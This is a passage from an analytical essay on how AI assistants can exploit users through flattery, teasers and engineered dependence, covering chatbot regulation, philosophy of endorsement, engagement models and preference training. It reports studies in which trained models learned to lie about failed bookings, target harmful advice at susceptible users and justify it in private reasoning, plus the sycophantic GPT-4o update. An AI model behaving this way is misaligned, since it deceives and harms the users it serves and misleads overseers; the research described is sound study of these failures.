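California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. As Rogers (2026) summarises it, companies must look for signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to crisis help. For minors, they must also block sexually explicit content, give regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human, and suggest breaks. The law requires these reminders and suggestions at least every three hours. An early draft of the bill would also have required companies to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

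The remaining duties mostly concern crises and information. Without breaching either, a company could remind a teenager to take a break and then answer the teenager's "ok, good night" with a teaser to keep the conversation going.

China has come closest to regulating how chatbots respond to goodbyes. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that would forbid providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence, and would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Services offering emotional companionship would also have to provide an easy way out and stop promptly when a user asked to leave, whether by pressing a button or saying so. Replying to "good night" with a teaser would probably conflict with that requirement.

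According to *The Regulators Just Redrew Your Product Map*, a newsletter from the design firm ZURB, China's rules exempt productivity agents. That exemption makes sense for a program that fills in spreadsheets, but less sense for a general assistant, which can help with a spreadsheet and discuss the user's marriage in the same evening. The EU proposal avoids this problem by giving companions and general chatbots the same duties.

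### Objections to the new rules

Roeingh objects to Article 14 mainly because nobody can tell where attachment becomes dependency. A child may find comfort in a chatbot without harm, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Providers would still have to predict the effect before release. He also points out that the article doesn't expressly address training, which often produces agreeable, human-like behaviour.

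The complaint about training seems weaker, because a duty to avoid certain behaviours applies however the model acquired them. The text only partly resolves the complaint about dependency. A breach of Article 14 requires both a simulated relationship and likely dependency, so comfort alone isn't enough. An auditor could check transcripts for Roeingh's own examples of the grey area, in which a chatbot gets upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. Providers could also run trials like the month-long one that varied a model's warmth, in which users of the warm model reported more distress at parting. But that trial enrolled adults, few people would want to repeat it on children, and the article doesn't define how much distress is too much. Without guidance, cautious companies will probably remove more warmth than necessary, and others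 will argue that their users are merely fond of the product.

The limit on memory has a more obvious drawback. If a child mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, a chatbot with no record of that conversation on Tuesday could miss something vital. The drafters anticipated this and allowed the use of earlier conversations where safety requires it. In practice, a provider has to keep some record to know when the exception applies. This could perhaps be just a note that the child was at risk, which the chatbot could use without also storing unrelated details such as the child's favourite song.

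The stronger objection is that limiting memory makes a chatbot less useful for ordinary tasks. A chatbot that helps with maths homework is better if it remembers that the child gets stuck on fractions, which isn't a safety matter. According to Roeingh, the Commission's reason for the limit is that persistent memory lets systems accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report for the European consumer organisation, likewise lists memory among the features that make companions feel like relationships. Memory may matter for long attachments, but not every tactic depends on it, since the teaser in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments worked on people who had started using the chatbot five minutes earlier. A limit that covered personal disclosures but not schoolwork might keep most of the protection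 with less loss of usefulness.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in US states. She argues that many repeat the flaws of social media laws, including age checks for everybody, outright bans and imprecise language about addiction. She fears the bills will cut children off from useful tools, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

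Much of this doesn't apply to the laws described here. California's doesn't ban minors from chatbots, and the KIDS Act relies on the parental controls that Ambrose recommends. She also praises a US Senate bill's emphasis on parents, who could set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications, so she accepts that these features can be a problem. Her point about age checks is harder to dismiss. The KIDS Act's duties apply unless the provider has established that the user is over 18, so an adult who wants an assistant to remember last week's conversation might have to prove their age first.

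A rule about how assistants respond to goodbyes would avoid most of these drawbacks. It needs no age check, because adults also want to be able to leave. It removes no useful function, because it applies only after the user has decided to stop, but for the same reason it would not help a child who never says goodbye.

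## What users would endorse on reflection

Reply D is accurate and lively, and it brings the user back every night. Whether that is a problem seems to depend on the user, so a rule about goodbyes can't settle it. One person may remember the late conversations as the best part of the week, while another may regret them every morning. This suggests treating an output's appeal as legitimate if the user, after calm and informed consideration, would approve of their use of the assistant and of what keeps them using it.

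Being informed matters most for reply B, which calls a mediocre story brilliant. The user likes B, but would probably like it less on learning that the assistant calls everybody's stories brilliant. Being calm matters more for C, because a teaser that works on a tired person at 1 a.m. may seem like a gimmick to the same person the next morning. Whether D passes depends on whether the user treasures the conversations or regrets them, and regret is enough for it to fail even if the user has no impairment that a clinician would recognise.

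### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the best-known account of how people can disapprove of their own desires. It distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about other desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. The paper compares two drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants to resist the craving and feels defeated when he fails, while the willing addict is happy to act on it and would try to restore it if it faded. Someone who saw only how often they took the drug couldn't tell them apart.

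The criterion for judging products adds conditions to Frankfurt's account, which was meant to explain free will and what makes someone a person. A user who loves hearing that their stories are brilliant, and is glad to love it, has no inner conflict. But their approval depends on a false belief, which is why the criterion requires the person to be informed.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just another desire, so it isn't clear why it should have more authority. This is a serious problem for the criterion. What people endorse usually overlaps with what is good for them, but neither guarantees the other. Someone raised to think that novels are a waste of time may calmly disapprove of an evening spent reading one, even if it was entirely good for them. The willing addict may know all about the drug and still approve of taking it.

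### What choices reveal

Economists have traditionally inferred what people prefer from what they do rather than what they say. Under the revealed preference approach, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, someone who picks one option when they could have had another shows that they prefer it. By this standard, a user who chats until two in the morning prefers chatting to going to bed. The approach avoids guessing at people's inner lives or relying on what they say they want, which is often more high-minded than what they enjoy.

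Addiction looks like an obvious counterexample, but Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) that it need not be. In their model, past consumption builds up a stock K, and a person's utility u depends on this stock as well as on current consumption c. A harmful addiction has roughly these two properties:

∂u/∂K < 0 and ∂²u/∂c∂K > 0.

The first means that past use makes the person worse off now, and the second that it makes an extra unit more valuable now. A long-term drinker, for example, feels worse in general but gets more out of the next drink. People in the model foresee both effects and take up the habit only if they expect it to be worth it overall. On this view, D's user accepted the tired mornings when taking up the habit.

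The theory predicts that people will cut down today if they learn that the price will rise next year. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi reported in 2001 that smokers respond to taxes that governments have announced but not yet imposed. They also showed that people with poor self-control would respond the same way if they look ahead, so testing this prediction can't show which of the two explanations is right.

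A better test is whether people want to restrict their own later choices. An unwilling addict might pay for a lock on the drinks cabinet, while a rational addict has no use for one because they expect to choose correctly later.

### Limits that people set for themselves

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran a test of this kind for *Digital Addiction* (2022). About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which they loosely grouped as social media.

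In one experiment, a random group of participants could earn $50 for each hour by which they reduced their average daily social media use over three weeks. Their use fell by 39% and stayed below the control group's after the payments ended, which suggests that social media use is partly habit. The drop during the payments doesn't show that participants lacked self-control, though, because people will do many things for $50 that they otherwise wouldn't.

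The time limits are stronger evidence. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps and did not pay them to use it. Over 12 weeks, this group's use fell by an average of 16%. People who were content with their future choices would have had little reason to set a limit that stopped them.

Allcott and his co-authors then fitted an economic model that included both habit and temptation, and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They didn't observe people without self-control problems, and the estimate is almost twice the reduction that the limits produced, so it depends heavily on the model. People who volunteer for a study of phone use may also be unusually keen to cut down. Even if the estimate is right, people with perfect self-control would still use social media more than two-thirds as much, which is evidence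 against treating heavy use as regretted use.

The 31% comes from a 2020 experiment on social media, so it can't be applied to AI assistants. The French survey in which many young users of AI companions wished they spent less time on them is closer to the subject, but it is weaker evidence because people can say they'd like to cut down without having to do it.

### Two selves and one user

A company that only wants its users to be happy can still misjudge what they would endorse on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

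In their model, two selves share one user. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead. The model is about feeds of posts or videos, but an item could also be one exchange with an assistant. It has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
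- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

A session therefore has two phases. It lasts an average of 1/(1 − q) items while system 2 is interested, and then p/(1 − p) more because system 1 keeps going. If T is the length of the session and S is the user's net benefit as system 2 judges it, their averages are

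E(T) = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E(S) = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

System 2 knows this in advance, so the user stays away altogether if the second expression is negative.

Suppose that each exchange is worth v = 1.5 to the user, an exchange's worth of sleep is worth W = 1, and q = 0.9. The user then wants ten exchanges on average and gains 0.5 from each. Here is what happens as the developer makes the assistant more moreish and changes nothing else:

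| Moreishness p | Average exchanges per session | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Engagement rises by 40% between the first row and the fourth, while the user loses four-fifths of the benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement gives the user exactly zero net benefit. In this example, that level is p = 5/6, with sessions of 15 exchanges. Slightly above it, the user quits. A developer who took long sessions as a sign of happiness would see steady apparent improvement until the user suddenly left.

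Suppose instead that the developer had left p at 0 and raised q to 13/14 by making the conversations interesting for longer. Sessions would again average 14 exchanges, so the developer couldn't tell the two assistants apart by average session length, even though the user's net benefit would be 7 instead of 1.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because what appeals to system 1 may also make an exchange more valuable to system 2. If v rises with moreishness, say as v = 1.5 + 0.4p, the user gains 5 at p = 0, 6 at p = 0.5 and 4.2 at p = 0.8, so the best amount is somewhere in the middle. This is probably the right way to think about D. Some liveliness makes a discussion of a short story better as well as longer, and the developer has to find out when adding more stops improving it.

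The model fits a feed better than a conversation, because a feed supplies the next item automatically, while someone talking to an assistant has to write something, which gives system 2 a moment to intervene. A teaser makes that moment easier to skip. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume, rather than prove, that the reflective verdict is the one that counts, since they treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. The sudden departure is also consistent with Becker and Murphy's theory, which predicts that strongly addicted people will quit abruptly.

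The model shows that developers need information other than engagement. They could ask users the next morning whether they were glad they stayed. Kleinberg and colleagues think even small amounts of such data could help.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic has adopted the criterion almost word for word. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues say that acceptable reliance is the kind "that a person would endorse on reflection". Their example is someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. If the person has said they want to improve their skills, the same help may no longer be acceptable. Likewise, the user with the short story might be delighted with a rewritten ending if it is a bedtime story, but regret accepting one if they want to become a writer.

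The constitution also tells Claude not to encourage excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's "genuine interest". This is a second standard, and the willing addict shows how it can conflict with the first. The constitution doesn't say which takes priority, but it does ask Claude to weigh people's long-term wellbeing against their right to make decisions about their own lives, without imposing its own idea of what is good for them. It suggests drawing on what people already know about being a good presence in someone's life. People tend to see flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful. This knowledge gives Claude guidance when it can't tell what a particular user would think. It also explains why the constitution's model of acceptable engagement is a trusted friend, who may sometimes suggest stopping but doesn't usually force it.

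OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the Model Spec, the company's published framework for how its models should behave. One section of the Spec commits the company to optimising replies for user benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". Whether time counts as "non-beneficial" depends on which part of a session is judged. In the example above, a session with p = 0.8 leaves the user slightly better off overall, so one could call the time beneficial. But the last four exchanges each leave the user worse off by 1 on average, with no benefit in return. To rule out such a design, OpenAI would have to judge the extra time that a design choice adds rather than the whole session.

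OpenAI describes this as a commitment about its intentions in training, which goes beyond directly measurable behaviour. The Spec also covers only the model, not the whole product, so a notification that draws people back into the app could comply with the Spec and still do what the commitment is meant to prevent.

Microsoft's position on dependence is harder to establish. In June 2026 Android Authority's *Microsoft literally wants to 'make people addicted' to AI* (2026) reported that leaked internal documents about Scout, an assistant that carries out tasks for its users, included a wish to "make people addicted" to it. Battelle Media's *Should AI Be Addictive?* (2026) reports the reply from Microsoft's communications chief, Frank Shaw. He said that Scout was for helping people get things done, not for encouraging dependency, and that the goal was to give people "more time back" rather than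 increase their screen time.

Three months later, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, the draft forbids models to help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, or resist correction and shutdown. Her summary doesn't mention dependence, reliance or engagement. The draft may still cover them, since it runs to 37 pages, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. But the rules Gibson describes are mainly meant to keep AI under human control, and a model could obey all of them and still keep a user up until three in the morning. One rule limits models to what operators, the businesses that deploy them, have requested, which would do little to protect users if an operator requested more engagement.

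### A judgement nobody has made

A user at 1 a.m. hasn't stopped to reflect, so the assistant has to guess from little more than the conversation what they would conclude if they did.

There may be no single right answer to what a user would endorse on reflection. A user may think on Sunday afternoon that late-night conversations with an assistant are worth a little tiredness, then think the opposite at work on Monday after four hours' sleep, despite being calm and well informed both times. The criterion doesn't specify which judgment counts as the reflective one, and designers may be tempted to choose whichever suits them.

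It is often better to ask users what they would endorse than to guess. For example, before it gets late, the assistant could ask whether the user would like it to mention the time after midnight. The answer would give the assistant the user's actual judgement instead of an imagined one, much as the limits in *Digital Addiction* did. The assistant can't ask about everything, because users would find constant requests for approval very irritating. The wording can also influence the answer. "Shall I keep you company tonight?" and "Do you want to stop at midnight, as you planned?" will probably get different replies from the same person.

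### A judgement the assistant has shaped

Asking users what they endorse doesn't help much if the assistant has already changed their answer, as two weeks of replies like B might. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what goes wrong in such cases.

In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she changes her mind and asks it to order some. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. Suppose developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it had learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, but she would have been horrified by it at the start.

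To make this precise, Carroll and colleagues use θ for a person's cognitive state, meaning everything that affects how they evaluate things, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and a person in a different state may give the same action a different score. Suppose that training adds up the scores people give at the time:

total = R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

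Here aₜ is the AI's action at step t, θₜ is the person's state at that step, and R is the score. Carroll and colleagues say recommender systems trained on clicks implicitly maximise a total like this.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he scores this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores seeing more at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories at every step gives the same total as doing nothing after two steps and a total 100 higher after three. Over three or more steps, this policy has the highest total, even though Bob would have objected to it at the start.

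Using only the person's original judgement has the reverse problem. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by that standard is to keep him one, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. They also describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that follows his original judgement would encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

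They call Bob's situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by every set of preferences he could end up with. They compared eight definitions of alignment for cases where preferences can change, and all had flaws. Some permitted influence that seems clearly objectionable, while others were so cautious that the AI would often do nothing.

The formal structure can't always separate good influence from bad either. Suppose Bob is a writer who hates criticism, and he gets frank comments on his drafts instead of the conspiracy theories. He scores the first comments at −100, comes to value them, and scores later ones at +100. The numbers are the same as before, but most people would now think the influence had done him good. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example, which can sound sinister or benign depending on the story attached to it.

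So a person's approval can't settle the matter unless we also know how they came to give it. We could strengthen the criterion by requiring that the person know this too. The writer would probably still approve if he learned exactly how the comments changed his taste. The user who got two weeks of B might not, if they also learned that strangers' stories had received identical praise. This resembles the disclosure test but covers the whole history of the relationship. It won't always work, because someone whose judgement has changed enough may approve of the process too, as the converted Bob presumably would.

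A developer can partly avoid this problem by asking people whose judgement the assistant hasn't yet affected. New users could read a description of a month with the assistant and say whether they would want it. They would know little about the experience itself, and good teaching and good friendship can also look unappealing from outside. But if new users mostly object to what established users mostly endorse, the developer at least knows that the disagreement needs explaining.

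Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic despite these results. People manage to help their friends in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count when preferences change, and the researchers suggest that AI assistants might be able to do so too.

### Overriding what people want now

The criterion can also make an assistant overbearing. For example, an assistant might refuse to talk after midnight because it guesses that the user would, on reflection, prefer to be asleep. This would override an adult's decision and irritate users, and the guess would be wrong for quite a few of them.

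This objection applies when the user wants something and the assistant withholds it. Users don't ask for most of the behaviour the criterion is meant to prevent, such as teasers and inflated praise, so leaving it out doesn't override their wishes.

Even then, how confident the assistant has to be depends on what it does. Let e be the probability that the user would endorse carrying on. Let b be the good that stepping in does if they wouldn't, and c the harm it does if they would. Stepping in is worthwhile on balance if

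(1 − e)b > ec, or equivalently e < b/(b + c).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentioning the time has b = 2 and c = 0.5. The assistant should then mention it unless it is at least 80% sure that the user would endorse staying. Refusing to continue might do more good for someone who would regret staying (say b = 4), but it is also far more insulting to everyone else (say c = 16), so it would be justified only if the chance of endorsement were below 20%. A rough guess about what the user would endorse is therefore enough to justify a brief remark, but rarely enough to justify a refusal. Refusing is much less paternalistic when the user has asked for it in advance, as Alice did, though Carroll and colleagues are right that her later change of mind also deserves some weight.

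A lonely user is a harder case than a tired one. A widower might talk to an assistant every evening because nobody else is around. He would probably endorse those evenings over silence but not over evenings with friends, which may not be available to him. It would be cruel to withhold the conversation because he would prefer a life he doesn't have. But he might approve of each evening and still disapprove of the year as a whole if the conversations had made it easier to turn down invitations. Askell and colleagues want Claude to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This seems about right, provided the assistant doesn't bring up those other sources every night. An informed judgement would also have to take into account the discouraging results of the month-long trial of warmer models.

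Role-play is easier to judge, at least at first. Suppose a user asks the assistant to play a jealous vampire who can't bear to be left alone. When the vampire begs the user to stay, the reply looks just like the manipulative goodbyes from companion apps, but the user asked for it and knows it's part of the story. They endorse the pleading, but that doesn't mean they endorse being kept from leaving. If they write "I really do have to go now, early start", the assistant should drop the character and say good night. If it can't tell whether the user or their character is leaving, it can ask briefly or have the vampire let them go.

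Fiction may still affect people who know it is fiction. A user who started the role-play for fun may, after some months, feel unable to get through an evening without talking to the vampire. Their original request is poor evidence of what they would endorse now.

Requested flattery raises the same problem of how far a request extends. A user might write, "I know this story isn't great, but tell me it's brilliant, I need the courage to read it out tomorrow." The assistant can give this praise, as it can give a pep talk before a job interview. OpenAI's Model Spec includes the opposite case of a user who asks to be roasted, where the request generally takes priority over the default against abuse. The Spec also lets the assistant adjust some defaults, such as tone, to suit the context, but requires an explicit instruction to override others, such as truthfulness. Under that rule, the assistant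 can use a warmer tone with a user who seems to enjoy compliments, but can give false praise only if the user asks for it.

A standing instruction to praise everything is more awkward. The user may have given it calmly and with full knowledge of what it meant. Suppose that three months later, when they are about to pay $300 for editing, they ask whether the story is ready to send to a publisher. They gave the instruction because they wanted encouragement, but now they are asking for help with a decision. The assistant should say that it has been praising everything because they asked it to, and then tell them that the story's middle is slow.

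## Training: how exploitation is learned and how a criterion could be taught

To make an assistant follow a criterion for exploitation, a developer mostly has to change how they train it. Much of the exploitation probably comes from training in the first place. If people rate flattering replies slightly higher than honest ones, ordinary preference training can turn that into a firm habit of flattery that no rater or engineer wanted.

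### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Suppose raters compare reply A, the honest and kind assessment of the short story, with reply B, which calls the story brilliant, and 60% of them prefer B. Developers commonly fit a reward model in which

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score the reward model gives a reply. A 60% preference makes r(B) − r(A) equal to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The scores are an accurate record of what the raters thought.

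The developer then trains the assistant to write high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before. If β is the strength of the penalty, training that fully succeeds multiplies the odds of B over A by

exp([r(B) − r(A)] / β).

With β = 0.1, this factor is about 58. An assistant that used to write B 5% of the time and A the rest now writes B 75% of the time. With β = 0.05, it writes B 99% of the time. The 40% of raters who preferred honesty barely affect the outcome, even though every step worked as designed.

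*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) gave early evidence that something like this happens. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) cites it for the findings that models tend to confirm users' beliefs and that people may reward answers that support their own biases. The 2024 paper adds that it remains unclear how much sycophancy comes from preference training and how much comes from pretraining.

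Models can be trained on engagement instead of ratings. Krishnan and Evans (2025) use likes, reposts and replies from Bluesky to train a model to write social media posts in *RLNVR*. They subtract each author's usual engagement so that famous accounts don't dominate, and they concede that high engagement may reflect controversy or manipulation. The subtraction doesn't correct for this, because a manipulative post can still get more engagement than the same author's honest ones.

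### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Four days later the company started restoring the previous version. OpenAI gives its account of what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe, in line with its Model Spec and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

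A small increase in the weight given to thumbs ratings can make training favour flattery. Suppose the primary signal puts response A 1 point ahead of a flattering response B, and thumbs ratings put B 3 points ahead of A. If thumbs ratings get 20% of the weight, A leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 30%, B leads by 0.2.

The review before release didn't stop the update. OpenAI's automatic tests gave good results, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the users' reaction. The user trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, much the same signals that had helped make the model sycophantic. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised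 to let behaviour problems block a release even when the test results are good.

OpenAI's early diagnosis of its own mistake is plausible, but the company didn't publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Better evidence that user feedback can teach exploitation comes from researchers who set out to test it.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it on those verdicts using Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a method that needs only good and bad examples rather than comparisons. They then collected new conversations and repeated the process. They built four settings:

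| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user badly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
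| Political questions | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, though nobody had instructed the model to manipulate anyone. It also appeared in models from another family with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users did. Each user's background suggested either that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, for the 2%, or that they were independent, for the rest. The model learned to encourage the 2% in harmful plans while giving everybody else sensible advice. This targeting also emerged when the backgrounds didn't describe anyone as gullible.

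Suppose 2% of users are susceptible. Ordinary users score good advice at +1 and harmful advice at −1, and susceptible users score them the other way round. A model that gives everyone good advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. A model that gives good advice to ordinary users and harmful advice to susceptible ones earns 1. The gain is tiny, but an effective training method will find it. A developer looking at average behaviour would see a model that gives good advice 98% of the time.

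Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent this. They mixed examples from standard safety datasets into the training, up to 75% of the total in some runs. The harmful behaviour didn't fall by much, but the model did better on safety tests, which is arguably worse than no change. They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

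The experiments had no real users, and Williams and colleagues accept that the feedback in the action advice setting was unrealistic. The result about the 2% matters more than the realism of any one setting, because it requires only that a few real people reward replies that are bad for them and reveal in conversation that they are likely to, as some probably do. Williams and colleagues also point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which preference training led models to mislead human raters about whether answers were correct.

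The researchers also found that when they let the trained model reason privately before replying, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. This is a problem for any criterion that relies on the assistant to examine its own motives. A model like this might pass the disclosure test by giving the same justification.

### Grading replies against written standards

The most direct way to teach a criterion is to write it down and have a grader apply it. The grader, usually another language model, reads the criterion and a reply, then gives a score used in training. Anthropic introduced a version of this in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI. The grader didn't write the story, which gives it one clear advantage over the user in judging B.

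Results so far are mixed. Williams and colleagues tried several vetoes, including one that used a prompt modelled on Constitutional AI and another that rated harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. None was clearly best. The vetoes removed most of the open encouragement of drug use and extreme politics from the training data, but the model still learned to produce such replies from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking and advice settings, the graders often failed to detect the manipulation.

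OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o even though its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and agreement with the Spec was among the reward signals. A written standard affects training only through what its graders detect and how much weight their scores get.

Narrower instructions for the grader might work better. Under Williams and colleagues' basic veto, the grader judged whether the assistant's behaviour was harmful, which requires a view about harm. Checking whether a reply mentions something and then withholds it requires only careful reading, and would catch reply C, with its teaser about the ending. But a model can learn to avoid exactly what the instructions describe and do something similar, as the remark about New York suggests.

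### Ratings given after the consequences

People usually rate advice before they find out whether it was any good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate. Its main example is a shopping assistant. A customer wanted an 8K television, but none of the three on sale had that resolution. A model trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two of them did.

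Let U(s) be the value to the customer of an outcome s. The two kinds of rating are then roughly

immediate rating = Σ P(s | what the customer believes) × U(s)

hindsight rating = Σ P(s | what is true) × U(s).

An assistant can raise a customer's immediate rating by giving the customer false hopes. Suppose a suitable television is worth 0.8 to the customer and an unsuitable one −1, and the assistant lies that an unsuitable set is suitable. If the lie makes the customer 90% sure that the set is suitable, the expected value, and so the rating, is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62 at the time, but −1 afterwards. If the assistant tells the truth, the customer doesn't buy the set, and the rating is 0 both times. The lie is therefore rated higher than the truth at first but lower in hindsight.

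The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfect. They can even come from the assistant's own model of the world, as long as what it told the customer doesn't influence the simulation. Errors in the simulation may then make training less accurate, but the assistant gains nothing by deceiving the customer.

Liang and colleagues trained models using feedback from another language model, then tested them with 200 people who shopped for items that had to meet specified requirements. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the item.

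| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people could hardly tell the two assistants apart. This is the clearest experimental evidence for changing when people give their ratings, but shopping is an easy case because the researchers specified what each customer needed, the assistant's answers came from a prepared set, and whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact. For the short story, a simulation would have to predict how an editor or a friend would react, and a language model that tends to flatter might well predict a favourable reaction.

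A deeper limit is that U stays the same throughout the mathematics, so hindsight corrects false expectations but not changed tastes. After two weeks of B, a user who learns that an editor rejected the story might decide that the editor is wrong and still give the assistant five stars.

### Waiting for real consequences

A developer could avoid simulation by asking users days or weeks later whether they were glad of the assistant's help. Liang and colleagues chose simulation partly because exposing people to real consequences is costly and raises ethical problems. That worry is smaller for an assistant already in use, because its users will experience the consequences anyway.

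The harder problem is working out which reply caused a later change in how someone feels. As a rule of thumb, detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups takes about 16/d² people in each. If a single reply changes how someone feels a month later by 0.01 standard deviations, detecting the effect takes about 160,000 people per group. If a month with a different version of the assistant changes it by 0.1, detecting the effect takes about 1,600. Delayed feedback is therefore much better suited to choosing between versions than to scoring individual replies.

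Follow-up feedback can also arrive too late. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and the sycophantic one lasted less than a week, so users surveyed four weeks later would have been rating a model that was no longer available. People who have given up on an assistant are probably also less likely to answer its surveys, and they may have the most to regret.

### How far ahead to optimise

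Another option is to give later rewards little weight in training by setting a low discount factor, written γ in the notation for reward prediction error. At γ = 0, only the reaction to the current reply counts. An assistant trained this way gains no reward from a teaser that brings the user back the next day, unless the user also likes the teaser when they read it.

Training a model only for immediate reward doesn't prevent flattery, because flattery is rewarded right away. The manipulation that Williams and colleagues observed arose in conversations of only one or two turns. They also tried training with a lookahead of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm. But training was unstable at that length, so they attributed the result to a weak method rather than to long horizons being safe.

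The dilemma for developers is that short-term ratings reward flattery, while long-term ones reward changing the user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant could treat the writer in one of three ways:

- **Honesty** earns a rating of 6 every night.
- **Flattery** earns 7 on the first night and 4 on later ones, as the praise wears off and the stories don't improve.
- **Remoulding** means persuading the writer that other readers don't understand their work. It earns 2 on the first night and 9 on later ones, once the writer has stopped showing stories to anyone else.

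The discounted total is the first night's rating plus γ/(1 − γ) times the later rating:

| γ | Honesty | Flattery | Remoulding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 43 | 83 |

Honesty earns the most reward only when γ is between about 0.33 and 0.57. If remoulding earned 5 on the first night instead of 2, honesty wouldn't earn the most at any value of γ. A developer doesn't know these numbers, and they would differ between users, so it would be unwise to rely on finding a safe intermediate horizon.

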